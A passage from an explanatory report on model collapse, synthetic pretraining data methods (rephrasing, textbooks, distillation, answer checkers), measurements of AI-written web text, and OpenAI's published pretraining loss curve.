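| The loss on real data rises severely | Yes | No |
| The loss is at all higher than with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| The loss grows without limit | Yes | No |
| The variance shrinks to zero | No | No |
| The scaling law changes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole categories of real content vanish or blur together | No | No |
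| Rare real content disappears | No | No |
| The model produces content unlike any real data | No | No |

Only two of the eight definitions distinguish between replacing data and accumulating it. We can learn little about language models from the last three rows, because a linear rule has no rare content to lose.

The same ambiguity explains a disagreement over the image models of Alemohammad and colleagues. In one series that kept the original photographs, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that doing so prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

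Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Position* that the catastrophic versions of model collapse depend on conditions that developers don't face. Training sets have grown, filters have improved, and developers have added new synthetic text to the older human text without replacing it. Collapse can also take a very long time. In the word-counting model of collapse, the number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the number of words multiplied by their entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that, with the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

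Their forecast is more cautious than that figure suggests. They don't expect average loss to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose rare content, though they don't know how much or how fast. They also think synthetic data may change the scaling laws.

### What the average loss can hide

People who still worry about collapse can accept every bound above and object that models still get worse, even if only by a limited amount. In the linear model, throwing away about 39% of the original data would also make the error 1.645 times as large.

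A model can also get much worse on a rare topic while its average loss barely changes. If one token in 10,000 concerns rare diseases and the loss on those tokens rises from 2 to 7, the model becomes nearly useless on that subject, but its average loss rises by only 0.0005.

A fixed training budget makes this worse. If a fact appears once in a billion tokens of human text, and 99 synthetic sets of the same size are added to the pool, a random sample of a billion tokens has a 1% chance of including the original sentence. Otherwise the next model can learn the fact only if an earlier model repeated it. Developers can avoid this by always including the human text instead of sampling blindly from the web, but only if they know which text is human.

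*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises another objection to averages, which is that theorists often average over many imagined sequences of models, but a developer trains only one sequence. This is a serious problem under replace, where the average variance can stay constant while almost every sequence collapses. It is less serious under accumulate because squared errors can't be negative, so if their average is at most 1.645*v*, no more than about 16% of sequences can have a squared error of 10*v* or above.

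The theorems also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don’t Collapse* proves that collapse is avoidable under standard statistical conditions, even as the share of real data falls toward zero, but that without some of those conditions it can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original data stay in the training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a maximum safe share of synthetic data that varies by task. Keeping human data protects well against a runaway rise in average loss, but nobody has shown that it preserves every rare fact or style.

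### One real data point

In 2026, press accounts reported that a single real data point could prevent model collapse. The claim comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which Physical Review Letters published in 2026. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* quotes one of the researchers saying that the data point stops models "from generating gibberish".

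The result concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as calls per hour. In each round, the model trains on *M* of its own outputs plus one new data point from outside. Standard maximum-likelihood training always ends in collapse without the outside point, but with it the model can settle into a stable range, even when *M* is huge.

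One outside point can matter among a billion because a larger *M* shrinks the random error in each round as well as the point's pull. Over *M* rounds, the random errors typically add up to about the natural spread of a single data point, and the pulls from the outside points add up to a correction of about the same size, so the effect of *M* cancels out.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. For a Poisson distribution with a true mean of 10, the formula from Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the fitted mean keeps fluctuating around 10 with a variance of 10/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of outside points per round. With one outside point per round, the typical error is about 2.2, the same as for the average of two real observations, however many synthetic points the model trains on. With 100, it drops to about 0.22.

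Jangjoo and colleagues found that a statistical prior, which pulls the model toward values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse in some cases, though the prior they tried failed for the Poisson distribution. They warn that large neural networks work in a very different regime. Moore-Colyer reports in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that the researchers planned to test larger models next.

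Other theoretical work also suggests that new real data helps. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that models can even improve when they train repeatedly on contaminated data, provided that some fresh information from the true source keeps arriving. *Model Non-Collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) studies the harder case in which nobody has labeled the samples as real or synthetic.

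### Ignoring what the model already predicts well

Another press account, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), describes a method published in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence that lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data. The preprint, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), reports that a fine-tuned model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. The researchers therefore changed the training penalty to ignore any token that the model already predicts with more than, for example, 90% probability. Training then concentrates on the less predictable tokens, where more of the rare content should be.

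They tested this on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a new batch of human text. This is harsher than the "accumulate" setting because the older human text doesn't survive in its original form. By the last stage, humans had written only about a sixth of the data.

The figure of 2.3 measures how many rounds of rewriting passed before accuracy on a test of remembered facts fell below 75%. Accuracy fell below that level between the first and second rounds with ordinary training, and after three rounds with the new method. On broader tests using Wikipedia text, the Llama model's average over three tests fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new method. The new method started and finished about two points higher, but its average declined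 just as much. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that a related training penalty leaves a self-trained model underconfident, and that one adjustment to the model's probabilities largely corrects this.

### Models that learn from one another

Most of these experiments follow one model and its descendants, but the web contains output from many companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network whose arrows show which models supply data to which others. The network also includes human data as a source that never changes. In each round, every learning model trains on new data from its suppliers.

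They prove that a model stays stable if every one of its suppliers gets information from a stable source, directly or through other models. The model collapses if even one supplier belongs to a part of the network with no such connection, so direct access to human data isn't always enough.

In the linear model, if model A learns only from its own output, its error after 100 rounds is 101*v*. Model B takes half its data from people and half from A. Because the error is squared, a quarter of A's error carries over to B, whose error reaches about 26*v* and keeps rising. Model C takes half its data from people and half from its own previous version, and its error stops at 1.33*v*. In general, the error of a model like C settles at *v*/(1 − *s²*), where *s* is the share of its data that comes from its own output.

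Real-world models look more like C than A, because their developers train them on large amounts of human text. A company that repeatedly retrained a model only on its own output and filled the web with the results would be a source like A, but developers could filter out its text once it became visibly bad. Variety among models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that it reduces the narrowing of ideas that repeated training can cause.

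### How much of the web is machine-written?

The best recent measurement is from the Pew Research Center. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The next table gives six-month averages for all pages, old and new, by type of web address.

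| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

They got these figures with a detector from the company Pangram, built on a small Llama model. It scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) based on statistical differences between human and machine writing, such as in word choice and sentence structure. They counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the 10% includes pages that people wrote and a chatbot edited, and it overestimates the share of purely synthetic text.

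The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, before AI writing was common, so most of those were probably false alarms. If the same rate still applies to human pages, the 10% flagged in July 2026 means that about 9% of pages were AI-written, not counting any AI text the detector missed. The results for .edu and .gov sites are too close to the false-alarm rate to show much.

Pew Research Center also compared the detector with Pangram's commercial version on 62,370 pages. The two agreed 96% of the time, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random would agree about 90% of the time. The published figures imply that only about half of the pages flagged by either detector were flagged by both. The detectors are much better at estimating the total number of AI-written pages than at judging a single page. Simple word counts, which don't rely on a detector,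 also support the upward trend. Em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, became about twice as common on newer pages between 2023 and 2026, although people may also be copying the style.

The 35% figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample. Pew Research Center notes that an analysis of new websites in the Internet Archive, using a different method, also found 35%. hi-tech.ua's *52% of texts on the Internet are already generated by artificial intelligence* reports a higher estimate from the company Graphite, based on 65,000 pages published between 2020 and 2025. The 52% figure can hardly apply to the whole period, since almost three of those years came before ChatGPT. According to the same article, only about 14% of the AI-generated content appears in search results.

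These shares are far from the conditions that cause runaway collapse. Suppose a developer threw away its old text and trained each new model only on pages like Pew's recent ones, with its own previous model supplying the synthetic 35%. In the linear model, the error would settle at 1/(1 − 0.35²), or about 1.14, times the error from the same amount of human data. This assumes that the synthetic pages contain only random errors. If they also differ consistently from human writing, the error floor from strong model collapse applies too. That floor is about 12% as high with a 35% synthetic share as with purely synthetic data, and 1% as high with a 10% share.

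Developers can do better than this because the older text still exists. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and *Position* notes that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of human text from before AI writing became common. Developers can also run a detector over newer pages and drop the ones it flags, though this also removes about 1% of the human pages. But for text about events after 2022, they depend on newer pages, where AI writing is most common.

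## How do developers train on synthetic data without degrading the model?

The experiments behind the collapse argument mostly trained models on uncurated text from earlier models. Developers who make synthetic data on purpose have a model rework existing documents, generate text with a stronger model, or discard answers that fail a test. In controlled studies, such data often made training much faster, usually when mixed with human text. This benefit is hardest to get on tasks where nobody can check the output.

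### Where the new information comes from

Synthetic data can teach a model something new only if the process brings in information from outside that model. There are four common sources:

- **A source document.** The facts come from a web page or an encyclopedia article, and the writing model changes only how they are presented.
- **A stronger model.** It knows things that the model in training does not.
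- **A checker.** A program runs the generated code or compares an answer with a known solution, and the developer discards the failures.
- **A human choice.** People pick the topics, write the instructions and decide which outputs to keep.

Like Schaeffer and colleagues, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argues in its *Synthetic Data Playbook* (2026) that the collapse experiments don't resemble real training. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* pointed out in 2024 that the *Nature* experiments never checked the quality of the generated text. Both are right about industry practice, but that alone doesn't show the practice works.

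### Rephrasing web text

Rephrasing has become the most common method of making synthetic pretraining data. It works like this:

1. The developer filters a web crawl and selects documents.
2. A fairly small language model receives each document with an instruction, such as to rewrite it as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, or a math problem with a solution.
3. Simple filters remove broken outputs.
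4. The developer mixes the rewritten documents with ordinary web text and pretrains a model on both.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixture of 60% web text and 40% rephrased text. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests. Nemotron-Synth is NVIDIA's rival set of rephrased text, mixed in the same proportion.

| Model and training run | Web text only | With Nemotron-Synth | With BeyondWeb |
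|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50.7% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion, 180 billion tokens | 53.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion, 180 billion tokens | 56.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The largest BeyondWeb model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the final score of the web-only model, a speedup of 7.7 times. Some of that gain is due to better sources, because the web text had gone through little filtering, while the rephrased documents came from a carefully selected collection. The 2.7-times speedup over Nemotron-Synth is a fairer comparison. The researchers also work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

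A smaller set of experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. Half the data was high-quality web text, and they varied the other half.

| Other half of the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| More high-quality web text | 46.2% |
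| A model's continuations of the text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the text | 46.7% |
| Low-quality web text, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The same text, rewritten | 49.2% |

Rewriting text already in the training set helped more than adding new text. The rewritten version contains few new facts, so most of the benefit must come from presenting the old ones in a way that is easier to learn or closer to what the tests require. Conversational style explains only a little of the benefit, since accuracy rose by less than a point when Maini and colleagues raised the share of real human conversations and question-and-answer pages in the web data from about 4% to 50%.

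If the information comes from the document, the rewriter shouldn't need much stored knowledge, so a small model should be enough. Three studies mostly support this. In *BeyondWeb*, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter gave a score only 0.4 points higher than a 3-billion-parameter one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but that using 70 billion parameters brought no further gain. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), the full account of Hugging Face's experiments, found that 1 billion parameters were generally enough.

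The method is cheap because small models can do the rewriting. Hugging Face produced its 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 hours of processing on H100 chips. At an illustrative $3 an hour, a trillion tokens would cost around $90,000. Paying experts to write as much would cost $45 billion, though they would add new knowledge, which the rewriting model mostly doesn't.

The format of the rewritten text made more difference than the size of the model that rewrote it. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The scores were low because the models were small. The best human-written web collection, DCLM, scored 13.8 points. Text rewritten as math problems scored 15.3, as tables 14.8, as lists of questions and answers 14.5, and as tutorials 14.3. Most older rewriting instructions,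 such as imitating Wikipedia, did worse than DCLM.

Rephrasing might also enlarge the supply of usable text. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web set with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0, still below DCLM's score with no synthetic text. In estimating the stock of usable text, Epoch AI discarded 60% to 90% of web text as unhelpful. If rewriting made all the discarded text as useful as the rest, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times as large. If training sets grew at their old rate, that would postpone a shortage by one to two and a half years.

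### Textbooks and exercises

A developer can also give the writing model only a topic and ask for a textbook chapter with explanations, examples and exercises. The facts then have to come from what the model learned in training.

Kang and colleagues compared synthetic textbooks with rephrased text in the largest controlled study so far. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens and measured the loss on held-out human text. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote all of the synthetic data for the main comparison.

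| Training data | Result, compared with web text only |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No clear improvement |
| One third rephrased | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times sooner in larger runs |
| All textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, which left a lot for rephrasing to improve, so the speedup would probably be smaller against well-filtered text. The advantage of the one-third textbook mixture also seemed to shrink as models got larger.

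With rephrased text, Kang and colleagues saw no sign of the error floor that the theory of strong model collapse predicts. In their fitted curves, almost every dataset containing synthetic text has a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. Estimates of irreducible loss are unreliable, so the measured loss up to 200 billion tokens is stronger evidence. The theory assumes that the real training data match the test data exactly, which an unfiltered web crawl does not. Kang and colleagues say their results with textbook-style synthetic text do resemble collapse. They studied only one round of training, so they can't rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

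*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, goes further and uses no ordinary web text at all. Its dataset, SYNTH, expands 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens:

1. The researchers start mainly from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which volunteers compile, and split the articles into passages.
2. A model with 12 billion parameters writes questions about each passage. A program randomly sets the type of question, difficulty, language and style, because a model left to itself keeps asking similar things. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer.
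3. Another model receives the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere, and writes out the reasoning and the answer. It learned to do this from a stronger model's examples.
4. A new model trains on the results from scratch, with no separate post-training.

The researchers trained a model with 600 million parameters this way on 158 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained identical models on Wikipedia itself and on educational PDFs, then briefly trained both to answer questions. The SYNTH model beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. It also came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

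Part of that lead comes from the stronger model's reasoning and from far more practice at answering questions, rather than from rewriting itself. SYNTH also did poorly in the Hugging Face tests, scoring 10.0 against 13.8 for DCLM. Those tests used much shorter training runs and a different question format, and the choice of test strongly affects the results.

The recipe also firmly limits what the model knows. When the researchers asked their largest model about subjects in its source articles, 82% of its checkable claims were correct. For subjects outside them, it declined to answer 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct. A web-trained model that takes similar compute to run declined 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

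### How much synthetic text is best?

Studies disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30% for rephrased text, though their finest search tested no share between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues found the best scores at 60% to 80%, with gains throughout the range from 10% to 90%.

The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human prose, and too much rewritten text makes that harder. Niklaus and colleagues used tests, many of which ask for facts or the contents of a passage. Training on question-and-answer pages and tables gives a model practice at similar tasks. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points, which alone added about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. But they lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3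 to 7.7.

In the Hugging Face experiments, adding human text to synthetic data always helped. Models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text came from the web. The difference was much smaller for synthetic math problems, where models scored 15.2 without web text and 15.3 with it.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model answers a set of questions, often writing out its reasoning, and a weaker model trains on those answers. In an early example described by Transformer, Stanford researchers trained a Meta model with 7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and got comparable performance for under $600. Hugging Face post-trained its SmolLM3 almost entirely on data from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

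Distillation is evidence against the claim that training on machine-written text must make a model worse, since the student improves. It is weaker evidence against the claim that progress will stall, because a student that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to overtake it. Distillation therefore helps explain how trailing developers catch up more than how the leading model improves. To surpass the best existing model, a developer needs one of the other sources of information. A reliable checker is the most useful of these because it can pick out answers that are better than the model's usual ones.

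### How good does a checker have to be?

To filter synthetic answers, a developer generates many, tests each one and trains only on those that pass. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's software does this for database queries. One model writes a request and another writes the query. A program then checks that the query is valid, and a model scores it against a list of criteria. The software records the reasons for each rejection, so the developer can see which step is failing.

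Real checkers make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes are tolerable in a simple case, where every question has two possible answers. Their result depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the share of generated answers that are wrong.
- φ is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer.
- ψ is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

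After checking, the right answers make up (1 − *p*)φ of the original batch and the wrong ones *p*ψ. The right ones are in the majority when

*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that this majority decides the outcome. With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted answers becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below the threshold, even though some of those answers are wrong, because the right answers outnumber the wrong ones. If *p* is above the threshold, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth.

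Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and writes 1,000 answers. A careful checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The training data then has 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so it is 87% correct. The threshold error rate is 1/(1 + 0.2/0.9), or 82%, far above the generator's 40%. The table shows results for different generators and checkers.

| Generator | Checker accepts (right / wrong answers) | Kept: right / wrong | Highest tolerable error rate | Does training succeed? |
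|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | Everything | 600 / 400 | 50% | Yes |
| Right 60% | 90% / 20% | 540 / 80 | 82% | Yes |
| Right 60% | 40% / 80% | 240 / 320 | 33% | No |
| Right 40% | Everything | 400 / 600 | 50% | No |
| Right 40% | 90% / 20% | 360 / 120 | 82% | Yes |
| Right 40% | 90% / 70% | 360 / 420 | 56% | No |

The theorem makes the idealized assumption that data are unlimited. Under that assumption, the generator in the first row, which is right 60% of the time, needs no checker because most of its answers are already right. With limited data, a checker does help this generator, and Feng and colleagues found in simulations that better checkers generally produced better models. In the third row, a checker that prefers wrong answers ruins data that would have been good enough without it.

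A checker that is accurate on average can also do badly on one type of problem. Suppose that on geometry problems the generator is right only 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 180 right ones and 400 wrong ones would get through, so the model would learn geometry mostly from wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that estimates eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. The model was trained on 200,000 examples and was right about 20% of the time. New models trained on its unchecked output did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. New models began to beat the original at a threshold of about 65%, equivalent to a checker that accepts every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. The theorem would have required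 a threshold of 80%. A weaker checker was enough here, perhaps because the wrong answers differed from one another and some were close to the truth.

The original model couldn't do this checking reliably itself. When it proposed 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but its top-ranked answer was right only 19% of the time. Finding the right answers took a separate checker, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also relies on one.

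### What developers disclose about synthetic data

By the counts given earlier, synthetic text made up about 47% of the training tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large and 45% for K2-Horizon. Hugging Face similarly says that the latest models train on about as much synthetic text as unaltered text. It also reports that NVIDIA rephrased around 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and that the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for GLM-4.5, about 2% of that model's 23 trillion training tokens.

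Other developers say they use synthetic data but don't say how much. According to Maini and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5, among others, report using rephrased text or benefiting from it. Greco and colleagues write that NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron 3 models describe generating data for code, scientific reasoning, database queries, web search and the use of software tools.

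Heavy use of synthetic data is optional. Microsoft used it for about 40% of the training mix for its small Phi-4 model in 2024, but excluded synthetic text from the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026. These figures don't measure how much of the synthetic text passed a reliable check.

### What still goes wrong

Loss of variety is the best-documented harm. Niklaus and colleagues compared two small models that turned web pages into math problems. Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in the larger sample began with "Problem:", a sameness the researchers call "template collapse". SmolLM2 was sloppier, with a complete solution in only 68% of the outputs they inspected, but its openings varied far more. Models trained on its data performed better, so variety seems to have mattered more than neatness. Maini and colleagues saw a related effect in long training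 runs, where the advantage from text in a single style leveled off while the advantage from varied text kept growing.

Checking the answers doesn't fix a lack of variety in the questions, and a model that writes its own questions tends to write the kinds it can already answer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own training questions while a stronger model checked the answers. In one example, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got better at money problems, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra, where it was weak.

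Luo and colleagues therefore directed new questions at the weak skills and kept those to which the model gave differing plausible answers. The average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%. It reached 71.9% with human-written data and 71.5% with ordinary self-written questions. The gains are small, but they suggest that developers can counter the narrowing if they measure individual skills as well as the average.

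Models trained on synthetic text also inherit the mistakes of the model that wrote it. *It's All Training* cites several studies in which false claims spread this way. The paper's method reduces the risk by tying every factual answer to a real passage. A textbook that a model writes from memory has no such safeguard. If the model consistently makes an error, the error will appear in thousands of documents, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce it.

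Code models can also deteriorate when they are trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered programs, as happened in earlier research cited in *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026). Programs are unusually easy to test, so developers can avoid much of this damage. But a wrong program can still pass an incomplete set of tests, so ψ is above zero even here. *SynthSentry* also reports a small experiment in which mixing synthetic text into fine-tuning data caused no loss of accuracy. The experiment did show a risk from filtering when the filter removed more text than was actually synthetic.

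The worry about collapse is strongest for work that has no reliable checker, such as essays, historical interpretation, advice and long summaries. Feng and colleagues tested this on news summaries written by a Llama 2 model. They selected the eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries, and these trained a better model than the full set of human summaries did. But that method requires human summaries. When the researchers used a Llama 3 model as the judge instead, the results were about as good as picking summaries at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2.

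In the theorem, a judge that can't tell good work from bad has ψ equal to φ, so the threshold is 50%, the same as with no checking. A developer can still ground the text in human documents and vary the instructions, but these steps don't establish whether an interpretation is sound or advice is wise. Feng told Transformer in 2024 that training on synthetic data would probably keep improving models, though possibly by less than human data would. The published experiments haven't ruled out smaller gains for tasks without a checker.

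## Did pretraining stop improving models between 2023 and 2025?

By late 2024 developers were disappointed with their largest new models, even though they had not run out of text or ruined their models with synthetic data. Reporters took this as a sign that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses two years later, so that claim can now be checked. OpenAI's loss barely changed from early 2023 to late 2025, except in one expensive model, and then fell quickly in 2026. Anthropic's fell more steadily.

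### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported on November 9, 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. Two days later, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On November 13, Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor on tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

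The reports relied mostly on anonymous employees. They did not make clear whether the new models had fallen short of what their scaling laws predicted or had only disappointed people who hoped for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Answering that required knowing the models' loss, which every company kept secret in 2024.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman warned customers that the model was giant and expensive and would not crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had tried it early, wrote that each 0.5 increase in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

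The table gives some of OpenAI's launch results. GPT-4o was the company's everyday model at the time, and o3-mini was a small model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
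| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, so the larger run did produce a better model. The margin was wide on factual questions, where a bigger model's extra stored knowledge helps most. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, easily beat GPT-4.5 at math and programming. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $1.10 and $4.40 for o3-mini.

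Altman also said at the launch that OpenAI had run out of graphics chips, and a model this large needed a lot of them. In April 2025 the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. GPT-4.1, released the same day as the announcement, matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks and was much cheaper to run.

The GPT-4.5 team relied more on loss than on benchmarks to judge its work. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team believes that a small improvement in loss can produce a disproportionately large change in a model's behavior. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI published no loss figures at the time.

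### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the measurements on November 22, 2026. OpenAI had tested all its base models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Private code suits this test because a web crawl is unlikely to have picked it up. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics".

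To turn a log-perplexity into a probability, raise *e* to minus that number. For GPT-4, *e*^(−0.91) is 0.403, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. For the model at 0.76, *e*^(−0.76) is 0.468, or about 47%. (These are geometric averages. The probabilities for single tokens range from almost zero to almost one.)

The three-decimal values in the next table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that reads off both companies' charts.

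| OpenAI model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

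A gain of six percentage points is small for a single token, but it compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the difference between 0.91 and 0.761 adds up to 14.9, so GPT-6.2 Astra assigns the exact text about *e*^14.9, or 3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 did.

The loss is nearly flat across the middle of the table. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining strength, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had more than a year earlier.

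However, the flat stretch contains fewer pretraining runs than models. GPT-4o and the first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss to three decimals, and o3 differs by only 0.002, as one would expect if OpenAI had built all three on much the same base model. If so, their similar losses can't show that scaling has failed. GPT-4.5, the one clearly larger model that OpenAI released in those years, did have a lower loss.

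Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had named, leaving out the unreleased one. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

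The ratio depends heavily on where the fit starts, because its denominator, the slope of the first line, is so small. Much of the early decline in loss took place between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss fell by only about 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. If the fit had started with GPT-4, the first line would have been almost level, and the ratio much higher than seven. The absolute change is easier to interpret. OpenAI cut the loss by about 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, most of it in under a year.

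### A backlog of research, or something new?

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, treats this as the default hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and chip supply kept growing. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of improvements at once and then do several larger training runs in quick succession. By outside estimates, the largest runs take about three or four months, which fits within the five or six months gw puts between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2.

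OpenAI's statements fit this account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that when the company released GPT-5.5, its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the result of two years of research, and Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow". The Information had reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was using a new model, code-named Garlic, to fix problems from one pretraining effort, and would apply the lessons to a bigger model.

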